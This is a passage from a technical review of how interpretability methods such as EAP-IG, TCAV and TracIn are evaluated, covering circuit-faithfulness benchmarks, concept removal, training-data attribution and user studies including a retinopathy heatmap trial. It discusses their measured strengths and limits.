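(a(x′) − a(x)) · ∂L(x)/∂a

where a is the component's activation, x the original prompt, x′ the counterfactual one and L the quantity to explain, such as the log probability of the correct answer. The version that scores connections is called edge attribution patching, or EAP.

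Saturation makes this estimate inaccurate, as it does a pixel gradient, so EAP-IG averages the gradient along a path between the two prompts. One common version interpolates the word embeddings at the bottom of the model, and the other interpolates the activations of one layer at a time, which takes longer. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit that recommends EAP-IG as its default, says the method satisfies completeness. The proof assumes that a component's activation moves in a straight line, but in the embedding version it usually doesn't. Because the formula multiplies the average gradient by the component's total change, the scores in that version may not add up exactly.

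Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, keep only the highest-scoring connections and replace all the others with their counterfactual activations. They then calculate

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m is the difference between the logits of the correct and the counterfactual answers. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the whole model does. They measure faithfulness for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upwards, and average its distance from 1. This average is zero for a perfect method.

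| Scoring method | GPT-2 Small, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Llama-3.1 8B, colour questions | Llama-3.1 8B, harder science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, embedding version | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

EAP-IG was the best method on average, with only five steps along the path. All the gradient methods in the table easily beat random selection, a much better result than Integrated Gradients had in ROAR. Patching each connection did badly on Qwen, although it involves no approximation. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they could run it on too few examples, and because the effects of single connections don't always predict the effect of removing many together.

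The benefit of averaging along the path is less clear. Across the benchmark's 11 combinations of model and task, EAP-IG came closer to the full model than EAP in four, tied in four and did worse in three. It did better than EAP in all 11 on a second measure, average faithfulness, where higher counts as better. But this measure can exceed 1. EAP-IG reached 3.20 for Gemma-2 on the names task, so its circuits preferred the right answer about three times as strongly as the full model did, because they left out components that push the output towards the wrong answer. Such circuits are useful for finding what helps the model succeed, but they don't reproduce its behaviour.

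Mueller and colleagues also include a model trained to contain a known circuit. The embedding version of EAP-IG scored 0.71 at finding the circuit's connections, where 1 is perfect. EAP scored 0.73, and the activation version of EAP-IG scored 0.81.

Later work has mostly refined EAP-IG. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight new methods from three teams. One team filtered out connections whose scores were positive in one sample of prompts and negative in another. On most tasks, its circuits were as close to the full model as EAP-IG's or slightly closer, but on Llama's colour questions the distance rose from 0.14 to 0.45. Another team averaged several methods, including both versions of EAP-IG, and raised GPT-2's average faithfulness on the names task from 1.85 to 2.43.

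*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) tried a different integration path, meant to avoid saturated regions, and found that it did not help. On the names task, the area under its faithfulness curve was −0.97, compared with 0.87 for EAP-IG. Alternative paths produce tidier pictures for photographs, but this result shows that they do not always improve faithfulness.

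All these scores depend on the counterfactual prompt, which has the same role as a baseline. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that different counterfactuals for one task can lead to different circuits. Its method instead looks for directions that the gradients of several paraphrases share. The paper reports that this method matches or beats the EAP family on 12 tasks in two small models, although the test still replaces components' activations with those from altered prompts.

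These results may not apply to scores from Captum, because `LayerIntegratedGradients`, with the counterfactual prompt as its baseline, scores activations rather than the connections between components. In *MIB*, scoring whole components did much worse than scoring connections, with a distance of 0.27 versus 0.03 for GPT-2 on the names task. This is probably mainly because keeping a component also keeps all its outgoing connections, so the circuit quickly reaches its size limit.

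### Removing a concept

A concept such as stripes doesn't correspond to a single pixel or activation, so removing it means changing the pictures or the activations. Comparing zebra photographs that have stripes with other photographs that don't isn't enough, because the groups may differ in other ways. Suppose the network responds only to grass, adding 1 to the logit when it is present. If 90% of the striped pictures contain grass but only 10% of the others do, the average logit differs by 0.8 between the groups, even though the stripes have no effect.

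The quantity that a removal test needs is the causal concept effect:

average over photographs of [F(photograph with the concept) − F(same photograph without it)]

In the grass example this is zero, as it should be. The second photograph is hard to make. Yang and Kim could make it because they had pasted the dogs in themselves, and TCAV matched the effects they measured more closely than the pixel methods did. A generative model could remove the stripes from real photographs, but if it also changes the lighting, the measured effect will include the effect of that change.

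A TCAV score ignores the size of a concept's effect, so even a perfect set of edited photographs couldn't confirm the score's value. The photographs could be used only to compare order, such as whether concepts with higher scores have larger effects, and even these comparisons can fail for the same reason.

The alternative is to remove the concept from the activations. With a CAV v of length 1, the simplest way is to subtract the part of the activation a that lies along it:

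a − (v · a)v

Any fault in the CAV affects this test too. In the earlier example with stripes and brightness, a striped picture with brightness d has the activation (1 + d, d), the logit equals the second unit, and the classifier's CAV points along (1, −1). Subtracting that direction gives (d + ½, d + ½), so the logit rises by a half. Removing the stripes from the picture itself would give (d, d) and leave the logit unchanged. The pattern-based CAV, (1, 0), gives the correct logit but changes the activation to (0, d), which also removes the brightness from the first unit. No unstriped picture with any brightness would produce that activation, and it might disrupt another part of the network.

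*MIB* replaces activations with real ones from another input, rather than invented ones. For example, a language model adding 17 and 25 should carry a one. The researcher replaces the activations thought to represent the carry with those from 30 + 47, which has no carry, and checks whether the answer changes from 42 to 32. This tests a precise claim, because a successful swap must change only the carry.

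Mueller and colleagues compared five ways of finding the right activations. TCAV wasn't among them, but the results bear on its main assumption. The best method overall, distributed alignment search, also looks for directions in a layer, but it learns them from the swaps, whereas a CAV's classifier learns only to detect the concept. For the carry in Llama-3.1, the learned directions gave the expected answer 54% of the time on average across layers and 65% in the best layer. For the position of the right answer in a set of easy science questions, they did so 84% of the time in the best layer. So some concepts have directions that a person can use to control the model, but finding them may take training on interventions. The lower carry result could mean that the search failed or that the model doesn't add in the way the researchers supposed.

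A Captum user can apply the same idea without the training by replacing the part of an activation along the "striped" CAV with the value from an unstriped picture. If the zebra logit barely changes, there is reason to doubt a high TCAV score for stripes.

### Removing training examples

For a training example z, the leave-one-out effect on a test example z′ is

ℓ(θ without z, z′) − ℓ(θ with z, z′)

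where each θ is the result of a full training run. A positive value means that the example helped. Nobody has to choose a filling or edit a picture, but the effect is usually tiny compared with the random variation between runs.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses the larger change produced by removing many examples at once. The researcher draws random subsets of the training data, each often containing half of it, and retrains the model on each subset. The predicted output for a subset is the sum of its examples' influence scores. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the retrained models' actual outputs, usually averaged over many test examples.

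Suppose four training examples, A to D, have scores of 3, 1, 0 and −2, and the output is the negative of the test loss, so higher is better.

| Subset | Predicted from the scores | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | −0.2 |
| A and C | 3 | −0.5 |
| B and D | −1 | −1.4 |
| C and D | −2 | −1.1 |

The scores put the subsets in the right order except for the last two, so the LDS is 0.8. Multiplying all the scores by ten wouldn't change the LDS, which makes it suitable for TracIn because Captum's TracIn scores aren't in units of loss.

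Even perfect attribution scores may not reach an LDS of 1, because the output also varies randomly between training runs. If the choice of subset and this random variation each change the output with a standard deviation of 0.05, perfect predictions have a Pearson correlation of only about 0.71 with the results of single runs. Averaging ten runs for each subset raises this to 0.95, but 100 subsets then require training 1,000 models. An LDS of 0.4 could therefore be poor or quite good, depending on how many runs were averaged for each subset.

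The LDS also assumes that the effects of training examples add up, which they don't when examples are nearly identical. It favours methods designed to predict the results of retraining, because that is what it measures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, discusses datamodels and a method called TRAK as ways to estimate those results, and places TracIn among methods that use the training trajectory. A datamodel is a linear formula fitted to the outputs of many retrained models, so fitting it directly optimises for a high LDS. TracIn divides up the progress of a single training run, and it can do this well and still get a low LDS.

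Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, tested TracIn against retraining with whole datasets removed. They fine-tuned T5-XL, a three-billion-parameter language model, on a mixture of four datasets with 256 examples each, then retrained it with each dataset left out in turn. They kept the number of training steps the same, so the model saw more of the remaining data. Otherwise, a large dataset could look influential only because removing it shortens training.

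In one of their two experiments, the test asked for the number after a given number, in digits. The training datasets were:

- the same task, with answers in digits
- the same task, with answers in words
- counting the letters in a word, with answers in digits
- counting the letters in a word, with answers in words

The true effects, rescaled to an average of zero, were 1.26, 0.69, −1.06 and −0.89, so the task mattered much more than the format. TracIn, with a checkpoint every 128 steps, gave 0.09, 1.58, −1.08 and −0.58. It ranked both datasets with the right task above the other two but swapped the top two. The second experiment used different tasks in the same arrangement, and TracIn swapped the top two again.

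The published averages allow a rough comparison of the methods, using the correlation between the estimated and true effects of the four datasets.

| Method | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Gradient dot product, final checkpoint only | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Cosine of the gradients, final checkpoint only | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Influence functions, Arnoldi version | 0.80 | 0.73 |
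| Unlearning the training dataset | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning the test dataset | 0.98 | 0.98 |

With four datasets in each experiment, small differences are weak evidence. But using the cosine helped in both experiments, which fits the earlier observation that examples with large gradients dominate TracIn's dot products. TracIn's extra checkpoints made less difference than using the cosine did.

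Isonuma and Titov propose the methods in the last two rows. One estimates a training dataset's influence by running gradient ascent on it from the trained model, which raises the model's loss on that dataset, and then measuring how much the test loss has risen. A single small step of plain gradient ascent gives the gradient dot product, while many steps also account for how the gradients change along the way. The other method unlearns the test data in the same way and measures the loss on every training dataset, so one run covers them all.

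Unlearning came closer to the retrained models than TracIn did and needs no saved checkpoints, though it isn't equivalent to never having trained on the data. Isonuma and Titov also report a clear advantage for unlearning when tracing toxic, biased and untruthful output to the eight pretraining datasets of a smaller model. TracIn might do worse on single examples than it did here, because summing the scores of 256 examples evens out some of their errors.

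### Which layers to count in a language model

The choice of layers can change a TracIn ranking a great deal in a language model, as the mathematics of the first and last layers shows. In the first layer, the embedding table, a text's loss has a gradient only for the tokens that occur in the text. If the model doesn't reuse the table for its output, the score for this layer is

Σ over the tokens w in both texts (G_w · G′_w)

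where G_w is the gradient for token w from the training text and G′_w is the one from the test text. Two film reviews that praise the same actor in entirely different words score exactly zero. Two unrelated reviews that share "the" and a full stop don't.

The last layer's score, by contrast, compares the model's final representations of two texts and its errors on them, so the texts can score highly without sharing a word.

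The first layer therefore gives higher scores to texts with the same vocabulary, much like a text-search formula, and the last gives higher scores to texts on which the model makes similar mistakes. Summing the scores over all layers doesn't remove this dependence on the layer, because the layers with the largest gradients will dominate the total. When the ranking changes with the layers used, a user can remove the top few hundred examples in each ranking, retrain the model after each removal, and compare how much the test loss rises. The comparison also needs several runs that remove the same number of examples at random.

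Of the three methods, TracIn has the best-defined form of removal, because leaving out a training example requires only a decision about how to train without it, while removing a pixel or a concept requires inventing a replacement. But TracIn doesn't directly estimate the effect of leaving an example out, and in the T5 experiments it separated relevant datasets from irrelevant ones without identifying the most important one. Integrated Gradients has come closer to estimating the effect of removal when what is removed is a connection inside a language model and the counterfactual prompt supplies the replacement.

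## Studies with users and reports from applied work

Removal tests compare a method's scores with a network's behaviour without involving users. In practice, people want explanations to help them with a task, such as grading an eye disease, or to discover something about a network, such as its reliance on dry grass in pictures. Researchers can test whether an explanation helps with a task by giving it to some people and not to others. To confirm a discovery, they need a separate test that doesn't use the explanation, such as editing the grass out of the pictures.

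An explanation can be accurate or useful without being both. A heatmap might make a doctor look at a photograph for longer and improve her diagnosis, even if it misdescribes the network. A TCAV score might correctly show one engineer that a model relies on a hospital tag, but mean nothing to most other people who see it.

### What people read from a pixel map

In the caption experiment described earlier, Kim and colleagues showed pixel maps to 50 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants picked the more important concept only 52% of the time. The experiment used two networks, one trained with captions that always matched the picture and one with captions that were always random words.

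Each person did six tasks about one network, covering three classes and two kinds of saliency map, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, they saw four pictures with their maps, rated the importance of the picture and the caption on ten-point scales, and rated their confidence.

In more than half of the conditions, the two importance ratings didn't differ significantly or the wrong one was higher. People were very confident about similar shares of their right and wrong answers, so their confidence didn't show whether they were right. Whenever one kind of map led people to the right answer, the other kind didn't, so a user who didn't already know the answer couldn't have known which kind to trust.

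Fifty people with six tasks each give 300 answers, so the 52% has a margin of error of at least six points. The method could therefore be slightly helpful, but it isn't reliable. For cabs, people thought that the network trained with matching captions relied more on the caption than on the image. Kim and colleagues count this as wrong, although accuracy without captions is only an approximate measure of what the network relied on. The result for the other network is clearer, because it was trained with random captions and had nothing to learn from them, yet people saw no difference in importance between caption and image.

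TCAV ranked the concepts correctly for the cab images, but the workers never saw its scores. The study therefore compared people's impressions of a map with scores calculated for two concepts that the researchers had already named. Adding up the scores in an Integrated Gradients map separately inside and outside the caption would also give a number for each.

### Predicting a network's answers

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) measured whether people could predict a network's answers, rather than using ratings of importance, which are hard to score. They gathered data from 1,150 participants, and about 30 remained in each condition of each experiment after screening.

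Each participant studied five pictures with the network's answers and, in most conditions, a map for each picture. They then predicted the network's answers for seven new pictures without maps, and repeated the procedure twice. Hiding the maps during the test matters because a map could reveal the answer without teaching anyone how the network works. One control group saw maps that highlight eye-catching parts of a picture and are made without the network.

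There were three tasks:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The network relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Half of the answers that participants saw were wrong, so knowing the animals didn't help.
- **Leaves.** The network separated two plant families that untrained people can't tell apart by shape.
- **Foxes.** The network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of the answers shown were again wrong.

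The table gives the share of the network's answers that participants predicted correctly in the last of the three sessions.

| Maps shown | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Unrelated to the network | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2% | 85.3% | 58.3% |
| Plain gradient | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
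| GradCAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

Over all three sessions, Integrated Gradients was significantly better than no map only for the leaves (p = 0.03). Its gain in the last session was larger for the huskies and wolves, at about ten points compared with seven, but a gain of that size can easily miss significance with 30 people per condition and a correction for multiple comparisons. Integrated Gradients probably helped a little on both tasks, but GradCAM was clearly better for the huskies and wolves. GradCAM highlights broad regions, which may suit a network that relies on snow, while fine details such as veins may matter more in leaves.

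No method helped with the two kinds of fox from ImageNet. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a map shows which regions affected the network's output but not which features of those regions mattered. If the ears are highlighted on both kinds of fox, a person still doesn't know whether the network responds to their length, shape or colour. Colin and colleagues also found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, which supports this explanation. However, the comparison covers only three datasets, and the foxes could differ from the other two in many ways besides how similar the classes look. One pair of classes is also a small sample of ImageNet.

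More surprisingly, methods that did well on a deletion test didn't help people more, and there were hints that they helped less. This may be partly because the deletion test is a poor measure, as the experiments with different fillings showed. But even a perfectly faithful map might be too intricate for anyone to learn from. Someone choosing a map for other people to use therefore can't rely on its deletion score and would have to test it with those people.

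### Eye doctors with a heatmap

Most participants in these studies were not experts, and none had to make a real diagnosis. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019), ten ophthalmologists, five of them retina specialists or training to be one, graded 1,796 photographs of the retina from 1,612 patients for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. They worked without help, with the network's predicted probabilities for the five grades, or with those probabilities and an Integrated Gradients heatmap.

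For moderate or worse disease, the study's results separate the effect of the heatmap from the effect of the network's grades. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the doctors detected, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom they cleared.

| Help given | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| Grades | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Grades and heatmap | 88.7% | 95.5% |

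Almost all of the benefit came from the grades. If 200 of 1,000 patients had moderate or worse disease, showing the grades would let doctors catch about 16 more of them but would also cause four more false alarms. Adding the heatmap would let doctors catch two more and cause five more false alarms. Both of the heatmap's effects are well within the study's margin of error, so they could be zero.

With the grades and the heatmap together, doctors graded patients with retinopathy more accurately (P < 0.001) but patients without it less accurately (P = 0.006). The heatmap may have contributed to the drop in accuracy for healthy patients. The scores in a healthy eye may be tiny, but if the software rescales them to full brightness, it can make a harmless patch of retina look like a sign of disease. A fixed brightness scale might avoid this, because tiny scores would then look faint.

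Sayres and colleagues also found that both kinds of help increased the doctors' confidence and the time they took. Grading became faster during the experiment, especially with the heatmaps, so some of the extra time was probably due to unfamiliarity. The increase in confidence is not clearly a benefit, because accuracy fell for some patients and, in the caption experiment, confidence did not predict whether an answer was right. They conclude that for most cases, showing the heatmap with the model's grades was no more helpful than showing the grades alone.

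### Concepts and training examples

There is less evidence on whether concept scores help people. Colin and colleagues describe one study in which participants looked for the features that biased a network trained on synthetic pictures. Participants given concept-based explanations were no more accurate than those given none. This fits the dog-breed study, in which participants tended to reject the faulty network only when they had both TCAV scores and a warning about what to look for.

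Researchers studying attribution to training examples have mostly asked people what they want. In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten people who work with machine learning in areas such as health care, recruitment and self-driving cars. None had heard of methods that attribute predictions to training data. People who only used a model mostly had no interest in its training data, or no time for it, but developers saw faulty data as a main cause of bugs, and one thought such a method could save time by finding it.

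They then surveyed 31 model developers with a mock debugging tool, which showed a mistake by a bird classifier and another by a credit-scoring model. Participants could choose:

- whether the tool ranked training examples by the effect of removing them, of changing their labels or of giving them ten times the weight
- whether it measured that effect on the loss, on the probability of the correct class or on the probability of the predicted class
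- how many training examples to see, from one to ten

The only significant preference was for seeing ten examples. Participants disagreed on the other choices, and the action they preferred depended on what they thought had gone wrong. For example, someone who suspects a wrong label learns more from seeing the effect of correcting it than from seeing the effect of removing the picture.

TracIn offers less choice than the mock tool did because its scores always describe the effect of training on an example with its existing label. Captum can return ten proponents, which resembles what the developers wanted, but it scores each one separately, so the list doesn't show the effect of removing all ten together.

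Nguyen and colleagues recorded preferences and didn't test whether anyone repaired a model faster. A mock-up can show ten examples as easily as one, so it isn't surprising that people asked for the maximum. Trust is another common measure with a similar weakness, because more trust is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy. *RelatIF* (2020) describes a 2019 study by Zhou and colleagues that showed people influential training examples along with a model's predictions and measured how their trust changed.

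### Findings about trained networks

Applied work often starts with a surprising score. Kim and colleagues ran TCAV on two public image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3, with concepts for colour, texture, gender and race. The "female" concept scored highly for the class "apron", and the concept for one racial group scored highly for "ping-pong ball".

The ping-pong result has some independent support, because other researchers had already found by a different method that the class was associated with that group. But Kim and colleagues knew this when they chose the concept, so TCAV only confirmed a suspicion. They also note that the signal got stronger towards the network's output. This could partly be an artefact of how TCAV scores behave at the last hidden layer. To confirm the apron result, one could edit photographs so that only the person wearing the apron changes, and measure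 the change in the logit.

Kim et al. also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy from 0 (no disease) to 4, and discussed the results with a doctor. At level 4, the concepts that doctors use for that grade had high scores, and an irrelevant concept had a low one. At level 1, a type of lesion labelled HMA had a fairly high score, although it is more typical of level 2. This seemed consistent with the network's errors, since it often graded level 1 patients as level 2. The doctor said she would like to tell the network to put less weight on HMA at level 1.

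A high TCAV score for level 1 is weaker evidence than it seems that HMA caused the mistake. It means that a small step towards HMA raises the level 1 logit, which by itself would make the network more likely to give the correct grade, level 1. HMA can cause the mistake only if it raises the level 2 logit by more. For example, if a step raises the level 1 logit by 1 and the level 2 logit by 3, the TCAV score for level 1 is high, but the prediction still moves towards level 2.

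A Captum user can test this by wrapping the model so that it returns the level 2 logit minus the level 1 logit, then running TCAV on photographs of level 1 patients. A high score would mean that HMA pushes the network towards the wrong grade. The user should also check that the HMA classifier is accurate on held-out photographs, because classifiers for clinical concepts did poorly in the melanoma network that Nicolson and colleagues studied.

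Even then, the explanation would need its own test. Researchers could compare error rates on level 1 photographs with and without HMA, or reduce the network's reliance on HMA and see whether it makes fewer mistakes. Kim and colleagues did neither, so the case offers a reasonable hypothesis about an error but does not confirm a repair.

The TCAV paper also suggests using the method to detect adversarial examples, pictures altered to fool a network. In its test, a GoogLeNet-style network classified fake "zebras", made from near-random noise or from photographs of other things, as zebras with 99% to 100% confidence. The TCAV scores for these pictures had a different pattern from those for real zebras. However, the test covered only one simple attack, and an attacker who knew about the check could also try to match the usual scores.

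Findings from Integrated Gradients also need confirmation. Biswas, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks in Diabetic Retinopathy Grading*, used it with GradCAM to investigate whether retinopathy networks rely on the same criteria as retina specialists. A map that highlights a lesion suggests that the network uses the lesion, and one could test this by editing the lesion out of the image and running the network again.

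### Finding real labelling errors

Of TracIn's applications, data cleaning has the clearest measure of success, which is accuracy after retraining. Pruthi and colleagues tested the self-influence ranking on errors they had planted, and assumed that a person would recognise each one on sight. But human checkers also make mistakes. In a set of 10,000 images with 4,000 labelling errors, a checker who misjudged 5% of the images would leave about 200 errors in place and spoil about 300 correct labels. That is still a large improvement, but in a cleaner dataset the same checker could do more harm than good.

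Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, used real annotators' errors instead of planted ones, which removes doubt about whether the errors are realistic. In the noisiest version of their CIFAR-10 labels, 40.2% were wrong. They trained two kinds of image classifier for 40 epochs, until the classifiers had learned 99% to 100% of the wrong labels, and saved five checkpoints along the way.

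Each ranking was scored by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label ranks above a randomly chosen right one. Self-influence from the final checkpoint alone scored only 0.73 to 0.76 on these labels. By then the networks fitted the wrong labels so well that the gradients on those examples had become small. TracIn with all five checkpoints did much better and remained strong in most tests, although its AUC fell to 0.84 in one with 60% random errors.

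This gives a Captum user good reason to save early checkpoints. The same experiments also partly answer the earlier question of whether TracIn beats a simple ranking by loss. Ranking by the loss after only two epochs worked nearly as well as TracIn, so a developer who has that checkpoint may not need to compute TracIn's gradients.

For cases where only the final network is available, Li and colleagues propose a rule that ignores the length of the gradient. For each training image, they take the absolute value of every entry of the gradient g and divide by the total:

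q = |g| / ‖g‖₁

The resulting list, q, shows which parameters the image would change most, but not by how much. The rule averages these lists for each class, then finds the class other than the image's own whose average is closest to q. If the image fits that class better after relabelling than it fitted its own class before, the rule flags the original label as an error and proposes the new one.

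Unlike normalised self-influence, this rule can find wrong labels, because it compares each image's gradient with those of other images. In networks that had memorised nearly all the wrong human labels, it flagged 31% to 72% of them, and 94% to 98% of its flags were correct. Its AUC was 0.94 to 0.96 on the noisiest CIFAR-10 labels.

Li and colleagues also retrained the networks without the flagged images. This raised test accuracy in all 22 of their noisy settings, by 11.6 points on average, while removing the same number of images at random changed it by two points at most. These gains came from their rule, not from TracIn. They are also probably larger than most developers would see, because the original networks had trained well past their peak test accuracy, and a developer who stopped earlier would start from a better model.

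Both methods depend on errors being fairly unusual. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes that the self-influence ranking assumes many correct labels and only a few wrong ones, with no systematic mislabelling. If a hospital always records one kind of fracture under the wrong code, a network will learn the wrong code easily, and those images will have low self-influence. A developer could correct the other labels and still miss this error, the worst in the dataset.

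The opposite mistake is to treat every unusual example as a fault. *Enhancing Autism Detection Through Gaze Analysis Using Eye Tracking Sensors* applies TracIn's self-influence to eye-tracking data and describes high-scoring samples as often outlying, mislabelled or inconsistent with the rest. In medical data, an outlier may be a real patient with a rare pattern. Deleting that patient's data could raise average accuracy but make the model worse for similar people. One health worker whom Nguyen and colleagues interviewed preferred correcting data to removing them, because medical data are hard to obtain.

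### Which cases get published

People are more likely to report successful uses of an explanation than failed ones, and those who learn nothing from a heatmap seldom write a paper about it. Summaries can also leave out unfavorable findings even when the full results are public. In a post about the retinal study for Google's research blog, *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models*, Sayres and Krause (2018) reported that the network's predictions and heatmaps made doctors more accurate and more confident, but didn't mention the lower accuracy for healthy patients.

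It illustrates the benefit with two photographs. In one, two of three unassisted doctors missed a sight-threatening case, and all three who saw the network's grades caught it. In the other, the network rated "no disease" most likely but gave some probability to moderate disease, and all three doctors who saw those probabilities chose the correct grade. Both examples compare unassisted doctors with doctors who saw only the grades, not heatmaps, so a reader could easily credit Integrated Gradients with improvements it did not contribute to.

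Applied reports would be easier to judge if they gave how many networks, classes and concepts the team examined, including those where it found nothing. They should also state choices that can change the result, such as the baseline for Integrated Gradients, the layers and example pictures for TCAV, and the checkpoints for TracIn.
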